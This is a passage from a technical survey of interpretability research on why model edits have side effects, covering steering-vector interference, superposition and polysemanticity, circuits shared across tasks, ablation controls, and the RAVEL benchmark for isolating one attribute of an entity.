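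Overlap between directions predicts side effects less well for whole behaviours. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built steering vectors for behaviours such as being concise or thorough, and measured how each affected 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%.

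A dot product is also symmetric, so if steering towards A promotes B, steering towards B should promote A. Among the pairs with clear effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26%. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Such results are possible if the direction that writes a feature into the activation differs from the direction along which later components read it. SAEs already allow for this, with separate weights for reading features and for writing them. If rⱼ is the reading direction, the spill becomes a(dᵢ · rⱼ). Suppose thoroughness and uncertainty have these directions:

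| | Writing direction | Reading direction |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, −0.3) |
| Uncertainty | (0, 1) | (0.3, 1) |

A push of 1 towards thoroughness raises the reading for uncertainty by 0.3, and a push of 1 towards uncertainty lowers the reading for thoroughness by 0.3, even though the writing directions are perpendicular. A check of their cosine would therefore predict no side effects. Ong and colleagues found an example of this problem in practice, where a steering vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusal. Developers who use that similarity as a safety check could miss the side effects they most want to avoid.

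The weights between layers can spread an edit further. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) argues that if features overlap in two layers, the connections between those layers must overlap too, so some connections link features that have no useful relation. The paper is an informal note, and Olah and colleagues ask readers to place low confidence in its claims. In toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions, two networks trained from different random starts agreed on the useful connections but not on the unwanted ones. A side effect that travels through an unwanted connection might therefore appear in one model and be absent from another trained on the same data. In a more complex toy network, unwanted connections could be as strong as useful ones, so size did not distinguish them.

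Most of this evidence is correlational, since it compares features that already have different overlaps. Miller and colleagues changed the overlap itself. They trained an SAE with a penalty on the squared dot products between its directions, inserted it in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, and adapted the model to work with it. They then replaced the feature for one first name with the feature for another on 30 maths problems about men, trying every combination of 12 names.

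The new name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the strongest penalty and 62.2% with none, and the model solved about as many problems in both cases. Less overlap therefore seems to have made the swap more reliable. The evidence that it reduced side effects is weaker. After the swap, answers kept 77.3% of their original wording with the strongest penalty and 76.3% with none, but only 74.6% and 73.0% with weaker penalties.

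### Whether features are directions

The formula assumes that features are directions, which Elhage and colleagues present as a hypothesis. They argue that networks should favour this format because a single neuron can pick out a feature that lies along a direction, while reading a feature stored another way would take several layers. They also admit that they have no satisfactory definition of a feature, and that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features.

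Researchers get their features from SAEs, which don't produce a unique list. Miller and colleagues cite findings that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts often learn substantially different features, and that a second SAE can break the features of the first into smaller parts. Researchers also choose how many features the list contains. Khan and colleagues used SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 features on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. By the Welch bound, the minimum average spill is about 6 times the squared push for the smaller list and 27 times for the larger, although the model and the edit are the same. The larger list may also split one concept into several close variants, in which case much of the measured spill would be between versions of the same concept.

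The formula also fails for features like weekdays, which are arranged in a circle. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and Monday is at (1, 0). An edit aimed at another concept that also adds 0.5 along (0, 1) turns the activation by 27 degrees, about halfway to Tuesday. If the activation had started at (0, 1), the same addition would have pushed it straight outwards without turning it. Whether the edit changes the day therefore depends on which day the text mentions, which a single overlap between two directions can't describe.

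## Other reasons a neuron responds to several concepts

Superposition is only one reason a neuron may respond to several concepts. The invented neuron for poisons and chess might respond to the word "poisoned", which also appears in the name of a chess opening, the Poisoned Pawn Variation. It might have come to respond to both concepts by accident early in training. Or the two concepts might have perpendicular directions that both have nonzero components along this neuron. Which edit would preserve the model's chess ability depends on which explanation is correct.

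In *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Chan (2024) suspects that superposition causes a substantial part of observed polysemanticity, but warns against equating the two. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026).

### Shared words and shared meanings

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, by Ait Hou and Hwa, tests how much of the overlap comes from words with more than one meaning. It compares the neurons that respond to a word in two sentences, using four kinds of pairs:

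| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (lender) | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| Different word | "bank" (lender) and a synonym | "bank" (lender) and an unrelated word |

The words were 407 nouns and verbs from a collection of texts in which people had labelled the meaning of each word. For each pair, the team computed the cosine similarity between the MLP neuron values at each word's last token. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, a shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning.

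To compare layers, Ait Hou and Hwa divide this gap by the full range:

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − both different)

R is 0 if word and meaning contribute equally, and 1 if the word accounts for all the overlap. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. If the two contributions add, as they roughly did, the word's share of the overlap is (1 + R)/2, or 87% in the first layer and about 65% in the last.

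The early figure isn't surprising, because both uses of "bank" begin with the same token vector. R is already 0.71 in GPT-2 for these starting vectors, before any layer has changed them. Later layers use the rest of the sentence to separate the two meanings. Synonyms also rarely mean exactly the same thing, so part of the gap may reflect differences in meaning that the labels don't capture.

A neuron that responds to both kinds of bank may therefore represent only the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for this. Averaged over layers, 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons that the score had flagged as polysemantic were no longer flagged after the correction. They consider this a lower bound, because they made the correction for only the 50 neurons that best detected each word. Even so, many polysemantic neurons probably have another explanation.

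### Sense-selective and sense-blind neurons

An edit aimed at one meaning of a word needs neurons that distinguish the meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa score each neuron by how far apart its average values are on the two meanings, A and B, relative to how much its values vary within each:

selectivity = |average on A − average on B| / standard deviation

A neuron is sense-selective for a word if its score is above 2. It is sense-blind if its score is below 0.5 and the word activates it more than it activates the median neuron. Suppose a neuron's values have a standard deviation of 0.8. If it averages 3 on lenders and 1 on riversides, its score is 2.5, so it is sense-selective. If the averages are 3 and 2.8, its score is 0.25, which is low enough for the neuron to be sense-blind.

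Fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons in any layer were sense-selective, and some of those may have scored high by chance. Each meaning had 5 to 15 sentences. Assuming normally distributed values, about 1.3% of neurons would score above 2 by chance with five sentences per meaning, and almost none would with ten.

The perplexity results given earlier for 53 words in GPT-2 came from removing neurons selective for one meaning. The team also removed neurons selective for the other meaning, sense-blind neurons and random neurons, 142 at a time. Each removal replaced the neurons' values with their averages at the word's position. Specificity is the absolute difference between the changes in perplexity on the two meanings.

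| Neurons removed | Specificity | Perplexity change on meaning A | Perplexity change on meaning B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for B | 2.52 | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Selective for A | 0.66 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Random | 0.32 | −0.64 | −0.32 |
| Sense-blind | 0.24 | −0.07 | +0.17 |

Ait Hou and Hwa summarise this as a 6.6-fold advantage for sense-selective neurons, which is the average specificity of the two selective groups divided by that of the sense-blind group. But most of the advantage comes from the neurons for meaning B. On sentences with meaning A, removing random neurons changed perplexity more than removing the neurons chosen for A did, although in the opposite direction.

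The low specificity score for sense-blind neurons is also ambiguous, because an edit scores zero whether it harms both meanings equally or has no effect. On average, removing these neurons had almost no effect, so these figures don't show that removing them damages both meanings. The tests on single words such as "match" are better evidence of that.

Removing any one group of neurons changed perplexity by less than 3 points and barely changed the distribution of predictions, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of around 0.001 or less. GPT-2 favoured words that fit the right meaning 73% of the time. Removing the sense-selective neurons lowered this accuracy by 8 percentage points, while removing the sense-blind ones lowered it by less than 1 point.

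The distinction may matter less in larger models. In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing sense-selective neurons changed the predictions 3 to 5 times as much as removing either of the other groups. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1.

### Finer units and weight edits

Switching from neurons to latents, the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), doesn't solve this problem. Ait Hou and Hwa examined SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. Depending on the layer, 18–36% of the latents active for a word with two meanings fired about equally for both. Quadrupling the number of latents made almost no difference in GPT-2.

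In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit with a different test. They took pairs of sentences containing the same word, such as "space" for the universe and "space" for a gap between teeth, and checked whether the most active latent was the same in both. Making the SAE larger improved the results at first, but the gains levelled off. Latents from deeper layers separated the meanings better, which fits the decline in R. A later layer may therefore be a better place for an edit aimed at one meaning.

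Some of the latents counted in the 18–36% figure may not detect particular words. One GPT-2 latent fired about equally for both meanings of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "win", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa say it encodes word form, but it probably tracks something much more general, since a latent that is active so often can't identify a word. Steering with it would still affect both meanings of "church", but so would steering with any feature unrelated to the difference between them.

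The same study also tested a weight edit with ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of an MLP block. The edit changed the model's prediction for one meaning of a word, and the study measured the effect on the other meaning. Restricting the edit to sense-selective neurons raised its selectivity from 0.519 to 0.540, while restricting it to sense-blind neurons lowered it to 0.512. The improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.002) but small. The paper doesn't define its selectivity score, so it's hard to tell how much damage the 0.021 increase prevented.

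### Neurons shared by accident

A neuron can also come to respond to two concepts when the network has plenty of neurons for both. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, explains it with a toy network. The network is like those of Elhage and colleagues, but it has at least as many neurons as features and is trained with a penalty that favours small activations.

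Before training, the weights are random, so each feature happens to be slightly more strongly connected to one neuron than to the others. The penalty then amplifies this small lead until that neuron represents the feature alone. With m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting out with the same leading neuron. Half of these collisions give the two features weights of the same sign, and training pushes at least one of them out. In the other half the signs are opposite, so the neuron is positive for dogs, say, and negative for airplanes. The ReLU at the output removes the resulting interference, and nothing in training separates the pair. With n features, the expected number of shared neurons is therefore

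n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m

For 256 features, this formula predicts 64 shared neurons in a network of 256 neurons and still 4 in one of 4,096. Experiments over this range matched the formula fairly well. The expected number drops below one only with more than 16,384 neurons, 64 times the number of features. Widening a network is therefore a poor way to eliminate accidental sharing, whereas a shortage of dimensions ends as soon as each feature can have its own dimension.

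Each training example contained only one feature, so features could share a neuron without causing errors. A commenter on the report predicts that the sharing would largely disappear if features often appeared together, because opposite values would then cancel. The team agrees that the one-feature assumption matters but argues that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. The penalty is also uncommon in real training, though Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect.

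When a neuron responds to several features by accident, the network needn't benefit. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) trained networks on 512 features, varying the starting values of the neurons' constants. Among networks with more than 512 neurons, those that started with negative constants ended up with more neurons that each responded to a single feature, and also performed better. In such cases the sharing results from the starting values, and different ones could have avoided it.

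In the example with dogs and airplanes, the two directions are exactly opposite. By the interference formula, a push towards one lowers the reading of the other by the same amount, even though the network has spare dimensions. But the neuron's value is positive for dogs and negative for airplanes, so setting only its positive values to zero removes the dog signal without changing the airplane signal.

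Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, use a more general version of this idea. They studied single coordinates of the vectors that pass between layers, and found that different concepts often occupy different ranges of the same coordinate. For each concept they define a range

average ± τ × standard deviation

where τ sets the width, and they change the coordinate only when its value falls inside that range. Suppose the invented neuron is usually between 5 and 6 on texts about poisons and between 7 and 8 on texts about chess. Editing only values from 5 to 6 would then spare the chess. Compared with masking the whole coordinate, range edits reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, or up to 14 in Llama-3.2-3B. The method works less well where the ranges overlap, as they do in early layers.

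### Telling the causes apart

A list of the texts that most activate a neuron can't show which of these causes applies, and may not even show that the neuron represents a concept. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that such lists contain recognisable patterns about as often for random directions as for trained neurons.

To establish superposition, Shi and colleagues require that the features' directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover each feature's value accurately. Showing that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions also requires counting the recovered features. If the directions are perpendicular, the features are merely misaligned with the neurons.

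Sometimes a neuron seems to respond to several concepts because the researcher's list of concepts lacks the single one it represents. A comment on Chan's post gives the example of someone who knows little thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks entropy. The direction responds both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so it looks polysemantic, although it represents one quantity. In other cases the concepts are separate but linked. For example, if two facts entail each other, changing one should change the other.

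SAE latents can also blend concepts that often occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that the blending depends on how often the concepts occur together, not on whether they are correlated. For example, two independent concepts that each appear in 90% of texts are uncorrelated, but they appear together in 81% of texts.

The table lists a test for each cause. The test for accidental sharing works only in toy networks, where the number of features is known. *Incidental polysemanticity* does not settle whether anyone could identify accidental sharing from a trained model alone.

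| Cause of the overlap | Test that reveals it | Could a finer edit separate the concepts? |
|---|---|---|
| More features than dimensions (superposition) | Count the features that a decoder can recover accurately, and compare with the number of dimensions | Partly. An edit along one direction still changes features whose directions overlap with it |
| Perpendicular features that don't line up with neurons | Estimate the features' directions and check that their dot products are near zero | Yes, by editing along one direction instead of changing the neuron |
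| A shared word | Compare the neuron's values on the word's other meanings and on synonyms | Sometimes, with sense-selective neurons or a later layer, but the measured gains are small |
| An accident of training | Train wider networks and see whether sharing continues after neurons outnumber features | Sometimes, if the concepts occupy different ranges of the neuron's values |
| Concepts that often occur together, blended in one SAE latent | Try texts that contain only one of them | Possibly, if the model itself represents them separately |
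| One concept that the researcher didn't recognise | Describe the single concept and check whether it predicts the neuron's value on new texts | No, because there is only one concept |

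## Components that several tasks share

An edit can also have side effects because the edited component does one job that many tasks need. Suppose an attention head copies names from earlier in the text. It might repeat the name of a mushroom in an answer about poisons and the name of an opening in a discussion of chess. Switching the head off would harm both answers. Dividing it into finer parts wouldn't separate the two uses, because the head does the same thing in both.

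### One circuit for two tasks

Early circuit studies each explained a single task, which left open whether models reuse the same parts elsewhere. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the indirect object task with Colored Objects, in which a prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. In both tasks the model has to pick one item from the text and copy it, although the tasks look different.

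Using path patching on GPT-2 Medium, the team found 32 heads in the indirect object and Colored Objects circuits combined, 25 of which (78%) belonged to both. In both circuits, some heads detect a repeated word and mover heads later copy the answer. Between these steps, the indirect object circuit uses inhibition heads to turn the movers away from the repeated name, while the Colored Objects circuit uses three heads to pass the movers information about which object the question is about. In GPT-2 small, however, the greater-than circuit shares essentially no heads with the indirect object circuit.

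GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Based on the indirect object circuit, researchers expected that if these heads attended to the wrong colours, the mover heads would attend less to those colours. They forced the three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to, to split their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

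Some of that gain was inevitable, because the experimenters had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, and the negative mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The mover heads' response is better evidence that the tasks share components. After the change to the inhibition heads, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7%, and their contribution to the answer roughly tripled. This response was predicted from the indirect object circuit, so the heads seem to do the same job in both tasks. A developer who switched off the movers to stop the model from repeating people's names would probably damage its answers about colours too.

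### The specificity gap

The circuits for two tasks may overlap because the tasks share an algorithm, or because the model needs the same components for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, argue that earlier studies of component reuse did not distinguish these cases. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the indirect object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard sets of ARC, a collection of science exam questions. They tested five models, which were Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3-4B.

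Li and Subramani scored every attention head and MLP block on 1,000 examples of each task, using two methods related to attribution patching. The first, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over five points between the corrupted and clean inputs. The second, RelP, changes the rules of the backward pass, for example by treating attention weights as constants. The top 10% of components formed an example's circuit, and a task's circuit contained the components that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits. They then set the outputs of the components in a task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

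Let D(A, B) be the drop in accuracy on task A after removing the circuit for task B. Then

specificity gap of A = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other five tasks B

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 70 points, and removing the other five circuits one at a time lowers it by 66, 72, 70, 69 and 68 points. Those five average 69, so the gap is 1 point, and the addition circuit is hardly more important to addition than the others are. Averaged over all six tasks, the gap also measures how much more removing a circuit harms its own task than the other tasks, because both comparisons use the same 30 results from removing one task's circuit and testing a different task.

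Removing another task's circuit did almost as much harm as removing a task's own, with an average gap of 0.7 points for EAP-IG and 5.4 for RelP. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points, so using zeros did not cause the result.

The main reason is that the circuits consist largely of the same MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no attention heads. Removing nearly every MLP block would probably ruin any task, so the small gap partly reflects which components the method selects. RelP's circuits in the two Gemma models contained about half of the MLP blocks or fewer, and the gap there averaged 13 points. In the other three models they usually contained more than half, and the gap was close to zero. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23% (components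 in both circuits as a percentage of those in either), compared with 56% for the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks.

A component that appears in only one task's circuit may not be specific to that task. Li and Subramani compared pairs of stricter circuits, which contained only components that appeared for every example. Removing the components that two circuits shared usually did the most damage. Removing the components found in only one circuit generally harmed the other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when the components found only in its circuit were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%.

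In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head sent 76% of its attention to the token that marks the start of the text. Another sent 74% to the body of the prompt, where it favoured the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in the indirect object task. This second head may have the general job of finding the words that matter, but attention shows only where a head reads from. Li and Subramani left the analysis of the MLP blocks to future work.

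### From whole components to neurons

Circuits made of single neurons gave a very different result, with specificity gaps of 29.4 points for EAP-IG and 26.8 for RelP. They hardly overlapped between tasks, except for the two ARC sets. But the neurons that mattered also varied between examples of the same task. Li and Subramani measure this with reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Under EAP-IG, median reuse was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons.

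An edit to the recurring neurons can therefore miss most of what the model uses on a particular input. Removing the neuron circuit for the indirect object task left accuracy unchanged, and an experiment with sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Removing the 256 latents that recurred across sentences also did no harm, but removing the most important latents for each sentence made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that select the name vary between sentences. Latents were otherwise about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

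Some of the neurons' advantage may come from the smaller size of the edit. In Gemma 2 2B, the average neuron circuit contained 2,242 neurons, less than 1% of the total, whereas the component circuits included most of the MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani built larger neuron circuits, using the top 30% of neurons per example instead of the top 10%, the EAP-IG gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points.

Side effects can be serious even when removing a task's neurons harms that task far more than others. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neurons eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55–72% of accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks. Removing another task's neurons still reduced accuracy on these four tasks by an average of 26–31%. The circuits ranged from about 170 neurons for the hard ARC questions to about 6,900 for the questions about colours, so some of that harm may come from the larger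 removals.

### What to compare an ablation with

Removing a large part of a model harms it even if the part has no special role in the task. Li and Subramani therefore compared each circuit with a random set from outside it, matched for size and for the mix of heads and MLP blocks:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

A value of 0 means that the circuit matters no more than the random set. EAP-IG's component circuits averaged 0.56. Some circuits can't be compared with a matched random set, however. When a circuit contains 24 of 26 MLP blocks, only two remain for a random set that should have 24. The random set then probably does too little damage, which makes the circuit look more necessary than it is.

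The randomly chosen control heads should also come from the same layers as the selected heads. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) repeated its random ablations ten times and found that their effects varied widely when the selected heads were concentrated in the first layer. For a greater-than task in Pythia, where the selected heads were spread over five later layers, removing random heads did almost nothing. A single random draw could therefore mislead in the first case, but would have been enough in the second.

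Beating a well-matched random control doesn't show that a component is specific to one task. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) selected five heads in GPT-2 small that mattered for copying a repeated word sequence. On new examples, removing one of these heads at a time lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads, of either kind, had as large an average effect. But the selected heads also mattered for arithmetic. The difference between their effects on the two tasks was only weakly distinguishable from the difference for random heads (p = 0.078), and a larger replication gave even weaker evidence (p = 0.274).

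Measuring accuracy would have hidden the damage to arithmetic, because GPT-2 small got none of the sums right even before the ablation. Its accuracy couldn't fall, so the heads would have looked perfectly specific to copying. Accuracy can also understate specificity. If removing either of two circuits reduces accuracy to zero, the specificity gap is zero even if one circuit matters more. Log-probabilities can still show a difference in both cases.

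A coding error can produce a similar confusion. Huang found that an existing program zeroed part of the attention block's output after the block had mixed all its heads' contributions, so it changed many heads' contributions at once. None of the five heads it ranked highest were in the top five from a correct ablation.

### Shared neurons in models that process images

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, examined which neurons four tasks share in two models that take both images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The tasks were answering questions about an image, reading text in it, writing a caption, and retrieving the matching caption from a set. All four used the same 12,000 images, so only the instructions differed. They selected the 1% of neurons that mattered most to each task, grouped the neurons by which tasks they were selected for, and switched off one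 group at a time.

The table shows the percentage of performance lost in selected results for Qwen2.5-VL. A negative number is an improvement, and a dash means the study gives no result.

| Neurons important for | Questions | Reading text | Captions | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 14.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Reading text only | −3.4 | 9.2 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Questions and reading text | 3.9 | 12.5 | – | – |
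| Questions and retrieval | 26.0 | – | – | 3.4 |
| Questions, reading text and captions | 4.8 | 3.8 | 16.1 | – |
| All four tasks | 4.1 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Random neurons | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

For every task in both models, the most damaging group of neurons to remove was one the task shared with question answering. Removing random sets of the same size did much less harm. Removing the neurons important to all four tasks also did less damage, so these models seem to share neurons in particular combinations rather than rely on one common core. Removing the neurons shared by question answering and retrieval reduced performance by 26% on question answering but only 3.4% on retrieval.

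Removing the neurons specific to reading text slightly improved performance on the other three tasks, so a side effect isn't always harmful. The study tested shared groups only on the tasks used to select them, so a developer can't tell from its results whether switching off the neurons shared by the question and retrieval tasks also harms captioning.

### A few units that every task needs

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of units whose removal makes a model collapse. They added noise to the input, ranked the units by how much their values changed, and set them to zero in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, between 3 and 45 units were enough. In three models with about 70 billion parameters, removing these units reduced the scores on all seven benchmarks to zero,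 including those for coding, maths and following instructions.

In two smaller Llama models, the team tested every subset of the four units they had found:

| Units removed | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

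This is an extreme case of interaction between components.

Qin and colleagues call these units critical neurons, but most are in the output of an MLP block rather than in its hidden layer. The search found the same units for any text longer than about ten tokens, whatever its subject or language. They may therefore supply a nearly constant value that the rest of the model depends on, like the neurons in Yavuz's capital-city experiment. Replacing each unit's activation with its average would test this.

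### One shared function or several separate ones

Two tasks may depend on the same component because it does one job for both, or because it contains separate mechanisms for each. Editing a smaller part of the component can change one task without affecting the other only if the mechanisms are separate. If the component does one job for both, a developer has to change something that differs between the tasks, such as the information that reaches the component.

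If a shared component does the same job in both tasks, an intervention developed on one task should have the predicted effect on the other, as it did for the inhibition heads of Merullo and colleagues. Evidence against this would be a finer unit, such as a neuron or a direction, whose removal harms only one task. Such units should exist if the component contains a separate mechanism for each task. It would be evidence against separate mechanisms if every finer unit that matters to one task matters to the other in the same way.

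By this standard, Li and Subramani's neuron results suggest that MLP blocks contain many mechanisms that tasks don't share. An MLP block has thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block while using entirely different neurons. Circuits can therefore overlap at the level of blocks without superposition, which Li and Subramani mention as a possible reason for the overlap.

Another way to test a component's supposed function is to remove the need for it. Wang, Hu and Jiang suspected that the neurons shared by question answering, text reading and captioning mattered to captioning because they helped the model read text in the images, so they covered the text and repeated the ablation. In LLaVA, the damage from removing these neurons fell from 14.3% to 4.4%, while the damage from removing neurons shared only by question answering and captioning rose from 5% to 11%. The same reversal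 occurred in Qwen2.5-VL. This supports a shared reading function and means that the side effects of editing these neurons depend on which images the developer tests.

Comparing lists of important heads isn't enough to determine whether tasks share a function. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that a head used in several tasks often produces a different output in each, so tasks with identical lists can still use those heads for different functions. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied how models reuse material from the prompt. Searches on different relations between words returned different sets of heads, but these sets contained a common core whose effect carried over to other kinds of relation. Tasks can therefore share a function even when their lists differ.

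Evidence that two tasks share a component is stronger if an unrelated task serves as a control. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) selected eight heads in Pythia-410M using prompts that contained only two symbols in different numbers. Removing these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points on a task that asked which of two claims more reports supported. Removing random heads matched by size and layer lowered it by 0.8 points. The selected heads may help to weigh evidence in both settings, but removing them would also lower accuracy if they mattered to almost every task. The first explanation would be more likely if removing them did not lower accuracy on a task with no evidence to weigh.

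A component can also perform the same operation on different information. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models a list of facts about which points in a small network were connected, then asked about one of the facts. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they changed early activations by the average difference between instructions asking for two different facts, without changing the written prompt. The same later heads then responded mainly to the other fact. One could describe these heads as passing on whichever fact the model has been asked for.

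The heads' influence on later components also changed between conditions. The team predicted how a later head would respond to a change in an earlier one, using responses measured either in the same condition or averaged over both. Same-condition responses gave a squared error 53.6% lower than averaged responses in Gemma, but only 5% lower in Qwen. Editing a shared head may therefore have different side effects under different instructions, even in the same model and with the same facts.

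## Choosing what to edit so that one attribute changes alone

When a language model processes "Paris", it encodes many facts about the city in one vector, including its country, continent and language. Suppose a developer wants to change the country to Japan and leave the other facts alone. Replacing the whole vector with the one for "Tokyo" would change the country, but probably the continent and language too. The developer needs to edit a smaller unit that encodes the country and little else.

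*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this problem that covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each kind of entity has at least four attributes, and cities have six: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. A test pairs a question such as "Paris is in the continent of" with a second text such as "Tokyo is a large city". The tester stores the residual stream at the last token of "Tokyo", copies part of it into the same layer at "Paris", and lets the model finish the sentence.

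### Four units of intervention

In the table, h is the vector at "Paris" and h′ is the vector at "Tokyo".

| Unit | New vector at "Paris" | How researchers find the part to change |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | h′ | There is nothing to find |
| Chosen coordinates | hᵢ′ for each chosen coordinate i, and hᵢ for the rest | Train a mask that selects coordinates |
| Subspace | h + WᵀW(h′ − h) | Train the directions in W |
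| SAE latents | Decoded from the latents of h, with the chosen ones taken from h′ | Train an SAE, then select latents with a classifier or a mask |

Huang and colleagues call the coordinates neurons, although they belong to the residual stream and not to an MLP block's hidden layer. To choose them, the team gives each coordinate a number mᵢ between 0 and 1 and sets

new hᵢ = (1 − mᵢ)hᵢ + mᵢhᵢ′

Training adjusts these numbers until the model answers with Tokyo's country. A penalty keeps the selection small, and training gradually forces every mᵢ to 0 or 1.

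For a subspace patch, the rows of W are k directions of length 1, all perpendicular to each other. The product WᵀW(h′ − h) is the part of the difference between the two cities that lies in the space these directions span. With a single direction v, the patch becomes

h + (v · h′ − v · h)v

Suppose h = (2, 1) for Paris, h′ = (−1, 3) for Tokyo, and v = (0.8, 0.6). The reading along v is 2.2 for Paris and 1.0 for Tokyo, so the patch adds −1.2v to h and gives (1.04, 0.28). This changes both coordinates but leaves the reading along the perpendicular direction (−0.6, 0.8) at −0.4. Swapping only the first coordinate would give (−1, 1), which changes the readings along both directions.

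Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a way to find the subspace. The researcher chooses k, starts from random directions and runs the model with the patch in place. Gradient descent then adjusts W, leaving the model's own weights alone, to reduce

loss = −log P(Japan), on a question about the country of Paris

This repeats over many pairs of cities. Nothing in the loss discourages the patch from changing the language as well, so Huang and colleagues added a term for each of the other attributes:

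loss = −log P(Japan) − average of log P(original answer) over questions about the other attributes

An SAE is trained without any information about countries or languages. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs to turn the 4,096 numbers of the residual stream into 16,384 latents, using 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each kind of entity. They then trained a classifier to predict an attribute from the latents and edited the latents it weighted most heavily. An SAE reconstructs its input imperfectly, so passing h through it changes h a little even if the researcher edits no latents.

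### Scoring an edit

RAVEL gives each edit two scores and averages them:

- **Cause** is the share of questions about the target attribute on which the edited model gives the other entity's value.
- **Isolation** is the share of questions about another attribute on which the edited model still gives the original value, averaged over all the other attributes.
- **Disentangle** = (Cause + Isolation) / 2.

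Suppose a tester takes ten pairs of cities that differ in country, continent and language. For each pair, the tester edits the model's activations to replace one city's country with the other's, then asks the model about all three attributes. The table shows invented results for a subspace patch and the two extreme cases.

| Edit | New country | Old continent | Old language | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle |
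|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
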